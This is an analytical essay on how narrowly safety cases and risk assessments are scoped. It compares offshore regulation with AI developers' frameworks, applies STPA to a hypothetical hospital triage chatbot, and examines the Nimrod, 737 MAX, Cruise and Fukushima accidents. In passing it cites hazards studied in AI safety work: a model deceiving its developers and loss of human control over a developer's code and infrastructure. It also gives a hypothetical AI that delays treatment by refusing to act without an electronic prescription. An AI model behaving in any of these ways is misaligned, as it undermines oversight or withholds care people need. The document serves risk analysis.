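In 2012 the Health Foundation, a British charity, reviewed safety cases across several industries to see what healthcare could learn from them. Buhl and colleagues draw on the review when they describe safety cases as recognised best practice in Britain and credit them with exposing gaps in reasoning. The review described how industries use safety cases and what people think of them. It did not compare accident rates at similar sites with and without safety cases, which could show whether they reduce accidents. Buhl and colleagues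 acknowledge that such evidence is hard to produce because of the nature of risk.

The offshore evidence consists almost entirely of before-and-after comparisons, and the cross-industry evidence is mostly description and professional opinion. It is reasonable to believe that safety cases helped offshore, since the inquiry identified specific failures and the regulations addressed them. There is much less reason to think their narrow scope helped, because neither the offshore record nor the review compares narrow safety cases with broad ones.

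### What AI developers have borrowed

Even good evidence from oil platforms would apply to AI only if AI developers built safety cases the same way, and Feakins and colleagues think they mostly don't. They point out that the leading proposals for AI safety cases cite the method's history in dangerous industries as a reason to adopt it. If developers leave out the techniques those industries rely on, they lose that reason.

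Some of the complaints from Feakins and colleagues are about how safety cases are constructed. In one published sketch, the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why that evidence is enough. Other researchers propose separate safety cases for stages such as pretraining, the first and largest phase of a model's training. Feakins and colleagues object that decisions at one stage affect the risks at the next, so an assessor who examines the stages one by one may miss how they interact. This objection directly challenges the testability argument, which depends on dividing a system into pieces small enough to examine.

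They also question how developers pick their hazards. Giving a model the wrong goal is a well-known hazard, but they ask whether an AI safety case limited to catastrophes would count it as one only once the expected damage reaches billions of dollars, and who would decide. A safety engineer would normally log the hazard first and then judge how much harm it could do. A developer who starts with a list of catastrophes may never record the milder cases, which could have given early warning of the severe ones.

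British safety law also requires a company that has found a risk to keep reducing it until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Under Google's framework, by contrast, the risk from a model is acceptable if the model reaches none of the listed capability levels. Google applies other safety measures to such models, but the framework does not require it to consider whether a cheap extra precaution would make them safer.

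Feakins and colleagues do not call for an unlimited scope. The top-level goal in their own worked example is to avoid catastrophic impact, and the example examines just two hazards, a model that deceives its developers and a model that helps people make weapons of mass destruction. They follow each hazard from development through to monitoring after release. Their criticism therefore allows a short list of harms but counts against using such a list to justify a short investigation.

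### Whether another process covers the rest

A narrow scope is defensible when the people who set it state what they left out and another process deals with it. The offshore regulations largely met this standard for everyday accidents, but AI developers meet it less fully.

| Scope set by | Left out | Other process named | Can that process stop the activity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offshore regulations, 1992 | Everyday workplace accidents | General health and safety law | Yes, inspectors can halt dangerous work |
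| OpenAI, 2025 | Persuasion | Rules on use, monitoring, investigations of influence operations | It can act against misuse; no limit stated for releasing a model |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Risks short of catastrophe | Usage policy, research on societal impacts | No limit stated for releasing a model |
| Google, 2026 | Risks below its severity levels | Its wider responsibility and safety practices | No limit stated for releasing a model |

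All three companies name some other work on the harms they leave out, which is better than naming none. OpenAI is the most specific, since it matches one harm with particular measures. Google refers to a suite of practices, so a reader worried about, say, emotional dependence on chatbots would have to find out which of them apply. Anthropic's societal impacts research may well discover a harm, but it cannot prevent one. Anthropic's periodic risk reports follow the same policy, so they also concentrate on catastrophe.

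Three companies are too few to estimate a rate for the industry. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the evaluation organisation METR, lists twelve developers with published policies, and these three are among the best resourced. If even these three seldom say who could stop a release because of an excluded harm, the other nine probably don't do so routinely.

Developers could fix much of this with little extra work. Next to each exclusion, they could name the person or body responsible and state what evidence that party reviews and what it can do if the evidence shows a problem. Where nobody is responsible, they could say so, which would show regulators where the gaps are. Exclusions that the safety case never mentions, such as the hospital's telephone callers, would still go unnoticed.

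## The argument for starting from losses instead of the product

A hospital that starts its safety work from the chatbot has little reason to think of the patients on the telephone line. Analysts in system safety, a branch of engineering that studies how whole systems cause accidents, start instead by listing the losses people want to avoid, such as a patient dying for lack of treatment. They then look for any combination of people, organisations and machines that could cause one. A patient can die while on hold as well as after bad advice from a chatbot, so the analysis should cover both.

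Nancy Leveson, an engineering professor at MIT, developed much of this approach. In *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, she argues that accidents can happen even when every component works as its designers intended. For example, a chatbot might send people with chest pain to a hospital's east entrance, which closes at 10 p.m. A patient who arrived later would be locked out, even though the chatbot met its specification and the door locked on time. Leveson concludes that software is neither safe nor unsafe by itself, because safety depends on the system around it.

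### Leveson's objection to safety cases

After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, many people wanted the United States to adopt safety cases for offshore drilling. Leveson, who was advising the presidential commission on the spill, studied the idea and opposed it. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) uses "safety case" narrowly, to mean an argument that a system is safe.

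The main objection is confirmation bias, people's tendency to look for evidence that fits what they already believe and to interpret other evidence to fit it too. Engineers who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and Leveson thinks they can always find some, even if it isn't. Leveson would have them look for ways it is unsafe. An engineer defending the hospital's first chatbot would report that nurses checked 5,000 answers and found none dangerous. An engineer looking for ways the chatbot could hurt someone might ask which patients never got as far as typing a question.

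Reviewers have the same bias, as Leveson argued in a mailing-list discussion, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014). There also have to be enough reviewers, with enough expertise to judge whatever argument a company chooses to make. By Leveson's count, Britain had about as many offshore inspectors as rigs, while the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500 installations.

In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Wilkinson, a former regulator of North Sea platforms, accepts Leveson's point about confirmation bias but says it is why regulators in Britain and Australia rigorously challenge every offshore safety case. Wilkinson found no source for Leveson's claim that industries using safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates, and thinks the North Sea figures do not support it. Wilkinson sees a similar weakness in detailed rules, because a government that imposes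 them is also claiming that anyone who follows them will be safe.

Wilkinson's defence is much weaker for AI, because hardly any AI developer needs a regulator to accept its safety case. Leveson's objection is therefore stronger against AI safety cases than against the offshore ones it was aimed at.

People who work on safety cases take the objection seriously. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins call the risk of confirmation bias a credible criticism. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports research showing that it is "extremely difficult, or even impossible" to produce a safety case free of this bias. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) says that a good safety case also investigates why the system might be unsafe. That would partly answer Leveson's objection, provided the investigators want to find problems.

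### STPA on a hospital triage chatbot

Leveson and Thomas turned the losses-first approach into a procedure called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) describes its four steps, which analysts repeat as the system changes.

Suppose the hospital's emergency department adds a triage chatbot to its website. People describe their symptoms, and the chatbot tells them to come in now, see their family doctor tomorrow or stay at home. A nurse watches the conversations and can overrule the chatbot. Before launch, the vendor tested the model on 2,000 past cases, and its advice matched that of a panel of senior nurses in 98 percent of them.

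In the first step, the analysts list losses, then hazards, and then set the system boundary. One loss is that somebody dies or suffers lasting injury because treatment comes too late. A hazard is a state of the system that could lead to a loss. One hazard is that a person needs urgent care and nobody at the hospital knows. Another is that more urgent patients arrive than the staff can treat. The system includes whatever the hospital can control, including its website, staff rota and telephone line, but not the family doctor's opening hours. Rismani and colleagues compare this to a roofing company that can put up a fence on the roof it is repairing, but not on the neighbour's.

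The second step is to draw a diagram of who controls what, with control actions running down and feedback running up. The hospital's managers decide how many nurses are on duty, and every week they see how many conversations the nurses completed. The nurse can overrule the chatbot and reads what patients type. The vendor can replace the model. The analysts find no feedback line from patients who were told to stay at home. If one of these patients collapses that night, the emergency department may never connect the collapse with the chatbot.

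The third step is to ask how each control action could create a hazard. Somebody might fail to take the action, take it in the wrong circumstances, take it too early or too late, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. STPA calls these unsafe control actions. The table gives five and marks those that a test of the model alone would miss.

| Who acts | Unsafe control action | Hazard | Would the vendor's test reveal it? |
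|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Tells a patient who is having a heart attack to stay at home | Nobody knows the patient is urgent | Yes, if the test includes similar cases |
| Nurse | Does not overrule that advice, with 60 conversations open | Nobody knows the patient is urgent | No |
| Chatbot | Tells 40 patients to come in within an hour, correctly each time, when two doctors are on duty | More urgent patients than staff can treat | No |
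| Vendor | Replaces the model before the hospital has tried the new version | Nobody knows the patient is urgent | No, the test covered the old version |
| Managers | Move nurses off the telephone line while some patients still depend on it | Nobody knows the caller is urgent | No |

In the fourth step, the analysts work out why each unsafe action might happen, and they call these explanations loss scenarios. One example involves the nurse with 60 open conversations. The managers have seen the 98 percent figure and believe that nurses rarely need to step in. But if 300 people a day use the chatbot and their cases resemble the test cases, it will depart from the panel's advice about six times a day, and the nurse has to spot those six. Hurrying also improves the weekly count of completed conversations. Without changing the model, the hospital could limit the number of conversations per nurse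 and telephone a sample of the patients who were told to stay at home.

An experienced ward manager might have foreseen the overloaded nurse without any diagram. The evidence that STPA finds what people would otherwise miss comes largely from its developers. Leveson reports that an analysis of an American missile defence system found so many ways to launch a missile by accident that deployment and testing stopped for six months. In many of these scenarios, every component was working as intended. In a joint project with Japan's space agency, STPA also found problems on an unmanned cargo spacecraft that had been missed by fault trees, which trace an accident back to combinations of failed parts. These findings are substantial, but they are possible causes of accidents and do not show that fewer accidents happened afterwards.

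### What the method turned up in three AI systems

Rismani and colleagues applied STPA to three AI systems and wrote a guideline, PHASE, from what they learned. The first system, under development in the Netherlands, estimates which premature babies are likely to develop sepsis, so clinicians can test them early. The second, in Canada, sets insulin doses for people with diabetes without a human approving each one. The third was a type of product rather than a specific system: image generators that some artists use to sketch scenes for videos.

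Rismani and colleagues concluded that the losses and boundaries analysts usually choose in STPA are "too narrow" for AI. Analysts traditionally concentrate on death, injury, and damage to property or the environment. For the image generators, Rismani and colleagues listed losses of creativity, diversity, accessibility, efficiency, quality and reputation. A traditional analysis would not have counted any of these as safety losses, so it would have had no loss to work back from. This criticism applies more to how people usually use STPA than to its definitions, since Leveson's *A True Sociotechnical Approach to Safety in Complex Systems* already counts damage to reputation, failed missions and legal trouble as losses.

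The usual boundary, around technical components that somebody can control, caused a different problem because developers told the researchers that they could choose the data and the design but had little control over what a model learned from them. Rismani and colleagues therefore drew boundaries around activities such as collecting data, building the model and using its output. With the image generators, they found "use of the demo" too vague to show whether anyone could control a given hazard, so they narrowed it to producing and publishing a particular storyboard. They had to define the use more tightly for more open-ended products, which is close to what defenders of a narrow scope recommend.

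The diagrams also showed that a system's role can change without any change to its software. Officially, the sepsis alert only advises the clinician, who makes the decision. But if a hospital requires its physicians to use the alert, the alert begins to direct their work, and Rismani and colleagues treat it as a controller. A test of the model's accuracy would give the same result whether or not the alert was required. Rismani and colleagues also found a kind of loss scenario that conventional STPA doesn't usually consider, in which retraining, updates or new uses change what a system can do faster than anyone revises the safeguards.

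The case studies show that STPA can be used on AI and that it leads analysts to look beyond the model, but they do not show how many of the hazards an ordinary review would have missed. No second team repeated the work or examined the same systems by another method. One researcher carried out all three analyses and checked the hazards against published work and with experts, and the co-authors reviewed the analyses. For the sepsis alert, the information came mainly from a preliminary meeting and a published paper.

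### Defining the setting before assessing the risk

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, agrees that testing the model is not enough but starts with the setting in which the system is used. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) borrows the idea of an operational design domain from self-driving cars. The domain describes the conditions in which a system is supposed to work properly. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in snow. A general-purpose model has so many possible uses that Khlaaf considers its risk intractable to assess until someone specifies a use. Khlaaf points out that aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design and have no procedure for approving "generic" vehicles.

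Khlaaf wants a wide description of each setting, although the argument so far resembles the case for a narrow scope. The description covers the application, the people involved, the ways harm could arise, protected characteristics such as disability and language, and the organisation's own assets. The people include those the model makes judgments about and those who label its training data. Assessors have to consider every category, even where they see no risk. At the hospital, considering language should lead them to ask what happens when a patient describes chest pain in a second language.

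Khlaaf also objects to treating a system as safe because it does what its makers intended. In system safety, the intention may be a source of harm. Suppose the hospital introduced the triage chatbot to reduce crowding, and it does so by persuading more people to stay at home. The chatbot works as intended, but some of those people may have needed a doctor.

If the hospital first defines the domain as "adults using the website", it excludes the telephone callers before anybody has listed a loss. Listing losses first may identify the callers, but the hospital could also end up with hazards from every service it runs. It could reduce the problem by drafting both the domain and the list of losses, then revising each against the other. That is harder for a developer whose model anyone can use. Khlaaf would require a separate assessment for each intended use, so much of the work would fall to the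 organisations that deploy the model.

### Putting ethics inside the safety case

Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, keep the safety case but change what it has to prove. They put an ethical argument at the top, arguments about each system in use, with its surroundings and staff, below it, and arguments about the models below those. They consider existing work on safety cases for frontier models essential, but object that it covers almost only large-scale dangers and treats the model apart from any particular deployment.

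The top claim is that benefits, remaining risks and limits on people's autonomy are fairly distributed among everyone affected. Supporting it requires showing, among other things, that no group bears risks without getting any benefit and that the system does not entrench existing inequalities. The hospital's telephone callers wait longer and gain nothing from the chatbot. A hospital that honestly checked whether any group bears risks without benefit would have to address those longer waits, even if the chatbot never gave a wrong answer.

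Habli and colleagues also want the system argument to reflect how people really work. In intensive care, nurses officially need a written prescription before they give a drug. In an emergency, a doctor may tell them to give it before the prescription is written. An AI system that refused to proceed without an electronic prescription would follow the official procedure but could delay treatment. Testing only the model's recommendations would not reveal this problem.

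The top claim is hard to prove. Habli and colleagues concede that there are few practical methods for turning ethical principles into concrete requirements. The hospital can count dangerous answers, but people who agree on all the figures can still disagree about whether the risk is distributed fairly. Leveson's objection is especially strong here, since someone determined to argue that an arrangement is fair can usually find an argument. Still, the claim puts the question of who bears the risk into a document that others can read and dispute.

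### Who chooses the losses

In the last three steps of STPA, analysts can only work back from the losses listed in the first step. In the triage example, the analysis included the telephone callers because the listed loss was that "somebody" dies after late treatment. If the analysts had written "a user of the chatbot" instead, they could have followed every later step correctly and still missed the telephone line.

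In the same mailing-list discussion, Leveson wrote that following a specific required process, unlike writing a safety case, "is not subject to confirmation bias", because nobody selects which information to give the regulator. This is fairly convincing for the third step, where analysts have to consider each way an action could go wrong whether or not they like the answer. It is unconvincing for the first step, because a hospital that is keen to launch can choose its losses as selectively as it could choose its evidence. Even careful researchers leave losses out. For the sepsis alert, Rismani and colleagues listed damage to a physician's reputation but not the spread of antibiotic resistance, which could harm patients elsewhere if false alarms led to unnecessary treatment.

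Drawing the boundary also takes judgment. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) study how a developer might lose control of AI systems it uses internally. They draw the boundary at the developer's organisation and define losses as outcomes the developer's stakeholders consider unacceptable. They concentrate on the loss of proprietary information and the loss of human control over the company's code and infrastructure. They assign deaths and the loss of human control over the planet to society, a higher-level stakeholder.

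They acknowledge that this appears to understate the stakes, but argue that mixing the two levels would make the analysis too diffuse to produce requirements anyone could act on. Separating the levels is sensible if somebody also analyses the higher one. But people can begin with losses, apply the method competently and still leave the public's losses to another study. The exclusion is at least stated. Carlucci and colleagues also expect different analysts to draw different boundaries, and say that such methods make these judgments auditable without removing them.

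An analysis can also cover a wider system and still consider a narrow list of harms. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) considers whole AI systems, including their tools and interfaces, instead of models alone. But it covers only catastrophic misuse and some kinds of loss of control, and puts job losses and algorithmic bias out of scope.

STPA therefore still relies on judgment to set the boundary, but it moves much of that judgment into the list of losses, which people without technical knowledge can question. A patient who knows nothing about language models can read "somebody dies because treatment comes too late" and ask whether it includes people who telephone, but could do little with a list of model capabilities. Rismani and colleagues recommend consulting existing lists of AI harms, industry regulations and the communities affected when choosing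 losses, and Ulrich's twelve questions could help to establish who had a say. If the hospital consults only people who filled in a form on its website, however, it will miss the telephone callers again.

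## Deployment context: accidents outside the assumed conditions in other industries

A hospital that overlooks its telephone callers may never find out, because nobody investigates a slightly longer wait. Crashes and meltdowns get much more attention, and investigators can often establish what conditions the engineers had assumed and whether the accident happened outside them. They have done this in detail for a British military aircraft, the Boeing 737 MAX, a driverless taxi and the Fukushima nuclear plant.

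### Thirty years of safe flying

On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod, a Royal Air Force surveillance aircraft, caught fire in flight over Helmand Province in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), Charles Haddon-Cave, the British lawyer who led the official review, attributes the fire to leaking fuel that ignited on an exposed hot pipe.

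The defence company BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team drew up a safety case for the Nimrod, with the technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser, according to a passage of the review quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. They finished it in March 2005, after nearly four years and at a cost of more than £400,000 (figures from the review, given in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*).

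Haddon-Cave found that many of the people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. This assumption made them unlikely to consider that the aircraft might have had a serious design fault for much of that time. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* notes that the review called the work "archaeological". The team dug up old design documents to demonstrate that the aircraft was safe, when it should have been looking for gaps. This closely resembles the confirmation bias that Leveson warns about.

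BAE Systems also left 40 percent of the hazards "Open" and 30 percent "Unclassified", according to the summary of the review reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The company had therefore listed many hazards without deciding what to do about them or how serious they were.

The 30 years of flying were also weaker evidence than they seemed. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* recounts how the review traced the loss to design flaws that engineers introduced in 1969, 1979 and 1989. When work on the safety case began in 2001, the Nimrod had flown with all three flaws for only about 12 years. Earlier incidents should also have served as warnings. In Ulrich's terms, the flying record was a false guarantor, like the solvent company's sister plant in the desert.

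Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes Haddon-Cave's conclusion that a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss. Nobody can prove this, but the pipe and the fuel system were both parts of the aircraft under analysis, so finding the danger would not have required a wider scope.

### A fault tested without its alarms

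Boeing assessed the fault that contributed to two crashes of its 737 MAX airliner, but tested it in a simplified form. The fault involved MCAS, software that automatically pushes the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicates that the nose is too high relative to the oncoming air. A false reading from one sensor could activate it.

Boeing rated unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as a "major" hazard, below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The rating determined how strict the requirements for equipment, procedures and training would be. Boeing based it on the assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it immediately.

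The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) examines how Boeing checked this assumption. Boeing put pilots in a flight simulator and moved the stabilizer, the tail surface that tilts the aircraft, as MCAS would have. The pilots felt the controls get heavier and saw the nose drop. But Boeing did not simulate the faulty sensor that could cause these effects. A faulty sensor can also make the captain's control column shake, which normally warns of an approaching stall, and set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagree. The test therefore left out several alarms that pilots would have to interpret at the same time.

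On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a faulty sensor reading. After the crew retracted the flaps for the last time, the software pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each push, but not fully towards the end, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after a similar failure, killing 157 people. That crew did discuss the switches that cut off the automatic movement, and apparently used them, but the aircraft was still badly out of balance and the pilots had to keep pulling back to hold it level. The switches appear from flight data to have been back on about half a minute before the crash, when the software pushed the nose down again.

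The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions had not adequately accounted for the effect of multiple alerts on pilots. It recommended that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, require manufacturers to consider every alert that could accompany such a fault, on the MAX and other airliners. When the NTSB published the recommendations, its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said these assumptions differed from what the crews had faced.

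Boeing told the NTSB that it used these assumptions for all its models, not just the MAX, and they were consistent with FAA guidance. This complicates Leveson's case for required processes. A required process may limit confirmation bias, but it can also lead to the same omission in every assessment that follows it. Engineers who faithfully applied the guidance could have left out the alarms without making a deliberate choice to exclude them.

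### Pulling over with a pedestrian under the car

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a street in San Francisco against the pedestrian signal when a human driver in a Nissan hit her. The impact threw her in front of an empty driverless taxi in the next lane. The taxi, which belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), ran her over and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later it started moving again to pull out of traffic, and dragged her 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries. The driver of the Nissan fled.

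Cruise had programmed its cars to pull over after some collisions, since a stopped car can block traffic and create new dangers. Engineers call this kind of stable stop a "minimal risk condition". The plan assumed the car would detect where any injured person was. Cruise had also designed the software to predict whether other road users would enter the car's path, but not whether they might hit each other.

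Both assumptions failed within a few seconds. The taxi was tracking the woman and the Nissan and predicted paths for them that were consistent with a collision, but it did not treat this as a danger. It then lost track of her. After running her over, it classified the impact as a hit from the side, which its instructions said to handle by pulling over. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but a map error prevented it from recognising that it could stay there. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) says the fault could occur after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path. The corrected software would have kept the taxi still.

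Cruise (2024) published two reports it had commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided the first impact, but it thought an alert driver would have noticed hitting something and would have checked before driving on.

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks the taxi could have avoided hitting her at all. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) points out that it accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 miles per hour while she was crossing its lane, although California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. He also cites Exponent's calculation that the taxi would have stopped in time if it had started braking when she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact. It sent the braking command about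 half a second after she landed. The calculation accounts for the delay in the brakes but includes no time for the taxi to recognise her, so it sets a demanding standard. Koopman's point about the acceleration is stronger, because a slower taxi would have had more time to react.

### How foreseeable was it?

Cruise staff described the scenario as "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, replies that cars hitting pedestrians and throwing them into other lanes is quite foreseeable. The disagreement depends partly on how much detail the description includes. A car rarely hits a woman, carries her on its roof and drops her in front of a taxi in the next lane, but it is much less strange for somebody to be lying near or under a car after a collision. The designers needed to consider only the second description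 to make the car wait for a person to check.

Insurance Journal (2023) reported Cruise's estimate that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. Before the accident, Cruise's cars had driven more than five million miles without injuring a pedestrian. By the statistical rule the hospital applied to its 5,000 test questions, five million miles without such an injury show only that the true rate is probably below 3 in five million, or about one injury every 1.7 million miles. The record was too short to reveal a danger as rare as the one Cruise later estimated.

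An event that is rare per mile can still be fairly common across a fleet. The recall covered 950 vehicle systems. If each vehicle drove 50,000 miles a year (an invented figure), the fleet would cover 47.5 million miles a year. On Cruise's estimate, that would mean anywhere from about one such collision every two years to nearly five a year.

The two commissioned reports also had narrow scopes. Quinn Emanuel concentrated on what Cruise had told regulators, who were angry that Cruise had not pointed out the dragging. The firm left the safety of the vehicles and Cruise's safety processes to people with engineering expertise. Exponent had that expertise but did not investigate Cruise's overall safety systems and culture. Smith (2024) notes that GM was also Quinn Emanuel's client, and that the firm's report covers Cruise's internal discussions at length but not GM's.

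Because of these exclusions, the public can read in detail how the taxi misjudged the collision, but not how Cruise came to accept that a car could move by itself after possibly hitting a person. Koopman suggests that public criticism of stalled robotaxis blocking the streets may have contributed. If so, Cruise created a worse harm, which nobody had yet suffered, by responding to one that many people had complained about.

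### Six reactors counted one at a time

Before 2011, nuclear engineers usually calculated the risk of a meltdown for one reactor at a time. The Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan had six reactors. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut off the plant's outside power, and a tsunami then flooded most of its emergency generators. All three reactors that were running when the earthquake struck melted down.

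An analysis of a single reactor can easily assume that neighbouring reactors are working and can supply it with power, equipment and staff. At Fukushima, the neighbouring reactors made the accident worse. An explosion at reactor 1 damaged cables and hoses that workers had laid to rescue reactor 2. Hydrogen from reactor 3 leaked into reactor 4's building and exploded there, even though reactor 4 had no fuel in its core. Radiation from one damaged reactor hindered crews working on another.

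A simple calculation shows how much the usual method could miss. Suppose each of six reactors has a 1 in 10,000 chance of melting down in a year, and their failures are independent. There are 20 ways to choose three reactors out of six, so the chance that exactly three melt down in the same year is almost exactly:

20 × (1/10,000)³ = 2 in 100 billion

On these figures, a triple meltdown would happen about twice in 100 billion years. If a flood with a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 could disable three of the reactors together, a triple meltdown would be about 500,000 times more likely. But the yearly risk for each of those three reactors would rise only from 1 in 10,000 to about 1.1 in 10,000, so an inspector who read the reactors' figures one by one would see almost no difference.

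Adding up the six single-reactor figures would not solve the problem, for two reasons that both applied at Fukushima. First, the sum gives the correct average number of meltdowns a year but doesn't show whether they happen together, which matters if three simultaneous meltdowns do more than three times as much harm as one, for example because crews run out of pumps. Second, the single-reactor figures are themselves too low if an accident at one reactor makes an accident at the next more likely and the analysts have left this out.

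An independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament concluded in 2012 that the disaster was man-made, and blamed the plant's owner, TEPCO, along with the regulators and the government. The International Atomic Energy Agency's 2015 report criticised a widespread belief in Japan that its nuclear plants were too safe to have such an accident. This resembles the belief that the Nimrod was safe anyway, but the Japanese belief had spread across a whole industry.

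### Multi-unit assessment since Fukushima

In 1983, analysts assessed two planned reactors at Seabrook in New Hampshire together, but the practice remained unusual. After Fukushima, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered plants in 2012 to prepare for losing power at every reactor on a site at once. Canada, which has several plants with four or more reactors, changed its rules in 2014 to require operators' risk assessments to consider effects across reactors. The International Atomic Energy Agency published a technical approach to multi-unit assessment in 2019.

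The American order improved planning and equipment, but it did not require plants to calculate the risk of an accident at several reactors at once. That calculation is difficult because six reactors can fail in 63 combinations, analysts have little data on how often one cause disables several reactors, and they must judge how well exhausted crews would cope with two emergencies at the same time. Regulators can therefore widen the scope faster than analysts can produce reliable numbers for it, as defenders of a narrow scope would expect. The American order seems a reasonable compromise, since a plant can buy enough portable pumps for all its reactors without knowing the exact chance of needing them.

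### Boundary errors and bad work

When safety work fails to prevent an accident, the fault may lie in its scope or in how well the work was done. The scope was at fault if competent people could have done everything well within it and still missed the danger. If they would probably have found the danger, the main problem was bad work.

| Case | What the scope left out | What went wrong inside the scope | Type of error |
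|---|---|---|---|
| Nimrod | Little that mattered to the fire | The team left hazards open or unclassified and missed the fire risk | Mainly bad work |
| 737 MAX | The alarms that accompany a faulty sensor | Boeing kept its hazard rating after a worrying simulator test | Both |
| Cruise | Collisions between other road users | The software misjudged the impact, and the map was wrong | Both |
| Fukushima | Several reactors failing together | TEPCO did not act in time on its own estimate of a much higher tsunami | Both |

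The Nimrod is the least useful of these cases for boundary critique, although writers on safety cases often cite it. The analysis included the fuel system, but the belief that the aircraft was safe anyway made people careless about hazards they were already supposed to examine. Asking what the team relied on as a guarantee, as Ulrich recommends, might have exposed this belief, but so might an ordinary check that somebody had closed every listed hazard.

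In 2020, after the NTSB's report, a committee of the US House of Representatives reported that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to the fault in a 2012 simulator test, and had found the result catastrophic. Boeing therefore had evidence against its assumption even without the extra alarms. TEPCO calculated in 2008 that a tsunami at the Fukushima site could reach more than 15 metres, well above what the plant could withstand. It asked for further study and had not built higher defences when the tsunami came. Higher defences might have prevented the disaster even if TEPCO had still calculated risk one reactor at a time.

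The Cruise accident is harder to classify. A person under the car was arguably inside the scope, because the company had designed a response to collisions with pedestrians and that response failed. The Nissan's collision with the woman in the next lane is a clearer boundary error. The taxi tracked both accurately until the Nissan hit her, so better sensors alone would not have enabled it to predict the collision.

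The distinction affects the remedy. More time and stricter reviewers would probably have improved the Nimrod safety case. But a stricter reviewer following the FAA's guidance could have checked every measurement in Boeing's simulator test and still approved it. A line pilot might have asked what other alerts would be going off in the cockpit at the same time.

### The problem with choosing disasters

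All four cases are well known because they ended badly, so they can't be used to estimate how often an exclusion leads to harm. Exclusions are also to be expected in a collection of accidents like this one, because if a safety argument is sound for the conditions it covers, any accident it was supposed to rule out must happen outside those conditions. Investigators who work backwards from the accident will then nearly always find an assumption that failed.

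Suppose 1,000 systems each have a safety case, and 900 of those cases have an important unstated exclusion. Nine of those 900 systems have a major accident, as does one of the other 100. The accident rate is 1 percent in both groups, so the exclusions make no difference to the overall risk in this example. But someone who studied only the accidents would find an important exclusion in 90 percent of them and might conclude that exclusions are very dangerous.

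The real investigations provide better evidence than such a count because the investigators traced how the excluded condition contributed to the harm. The NTSB found that the alarms Boeing had left out of its safety assessment went off on both accident flights, and that the pilots' responses differed from what Boeing had assumed. It is therefore reasonable to believe that the exclusion contributed to the crashes. But someone writing a new safety case can't use that finding to judge how worried to be about an untested combination of alarms in another machine.

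Some events outside the assumed conditions end without disaster. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same sensor fault. The control column shook for the whole flight, and the software repeatedly pushed the nose down. The captain used the cutoff switches, the crew trimmed the aircraft by hand, and they landed safely. At Fukushima Daini, a second plant a few kilometres down the coast, the same tsunami knocked out cooling at three of the four reactors. One outside power line survived, and workers brought all four reactors under control.

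Cruise also had a milder accident earlier in 2023, when one of its cars ran into the back of a city bus, causing minor damage and no injuries. Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls* admits the company did not expect this to happen "under any conditions". Kyle Vogt, its chief executive at the time, called the fault "exceptionally rare" and cited more than a million driverless miles, according to The Robot Report. Cruise updated the whole fleet within two days. An assumption failed here too, but few people would include this collision in a list of safety disasters.

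To estimate how often exclusions cause harm, researchers would need to choose a sample of safety cases when regulators approve them, record what each leaves out, and follow the systems for years, including those that never have an accident. Counting near misses would make the study quicker because they are more common than disasters, but only if people report them fully. After the safe Lion Air landing, the captain told an engineer about the airspeed and altitude alerts and one other warning light. According to the NTSB's account, he did not report the software repeatedly pushing the nose down.

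## Deployment context: uses and tests that AI risk assessments left out

AI risk assessments rarely get the scrutiny that follows an air crash, and the clearest record of an omission in one comes from the company that wrote the assessment. Anthropic published a risk report in February 2026, found that the report had left out a large group of people, and disclosed the omission in a second report in August.

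### The contractors nobody counted

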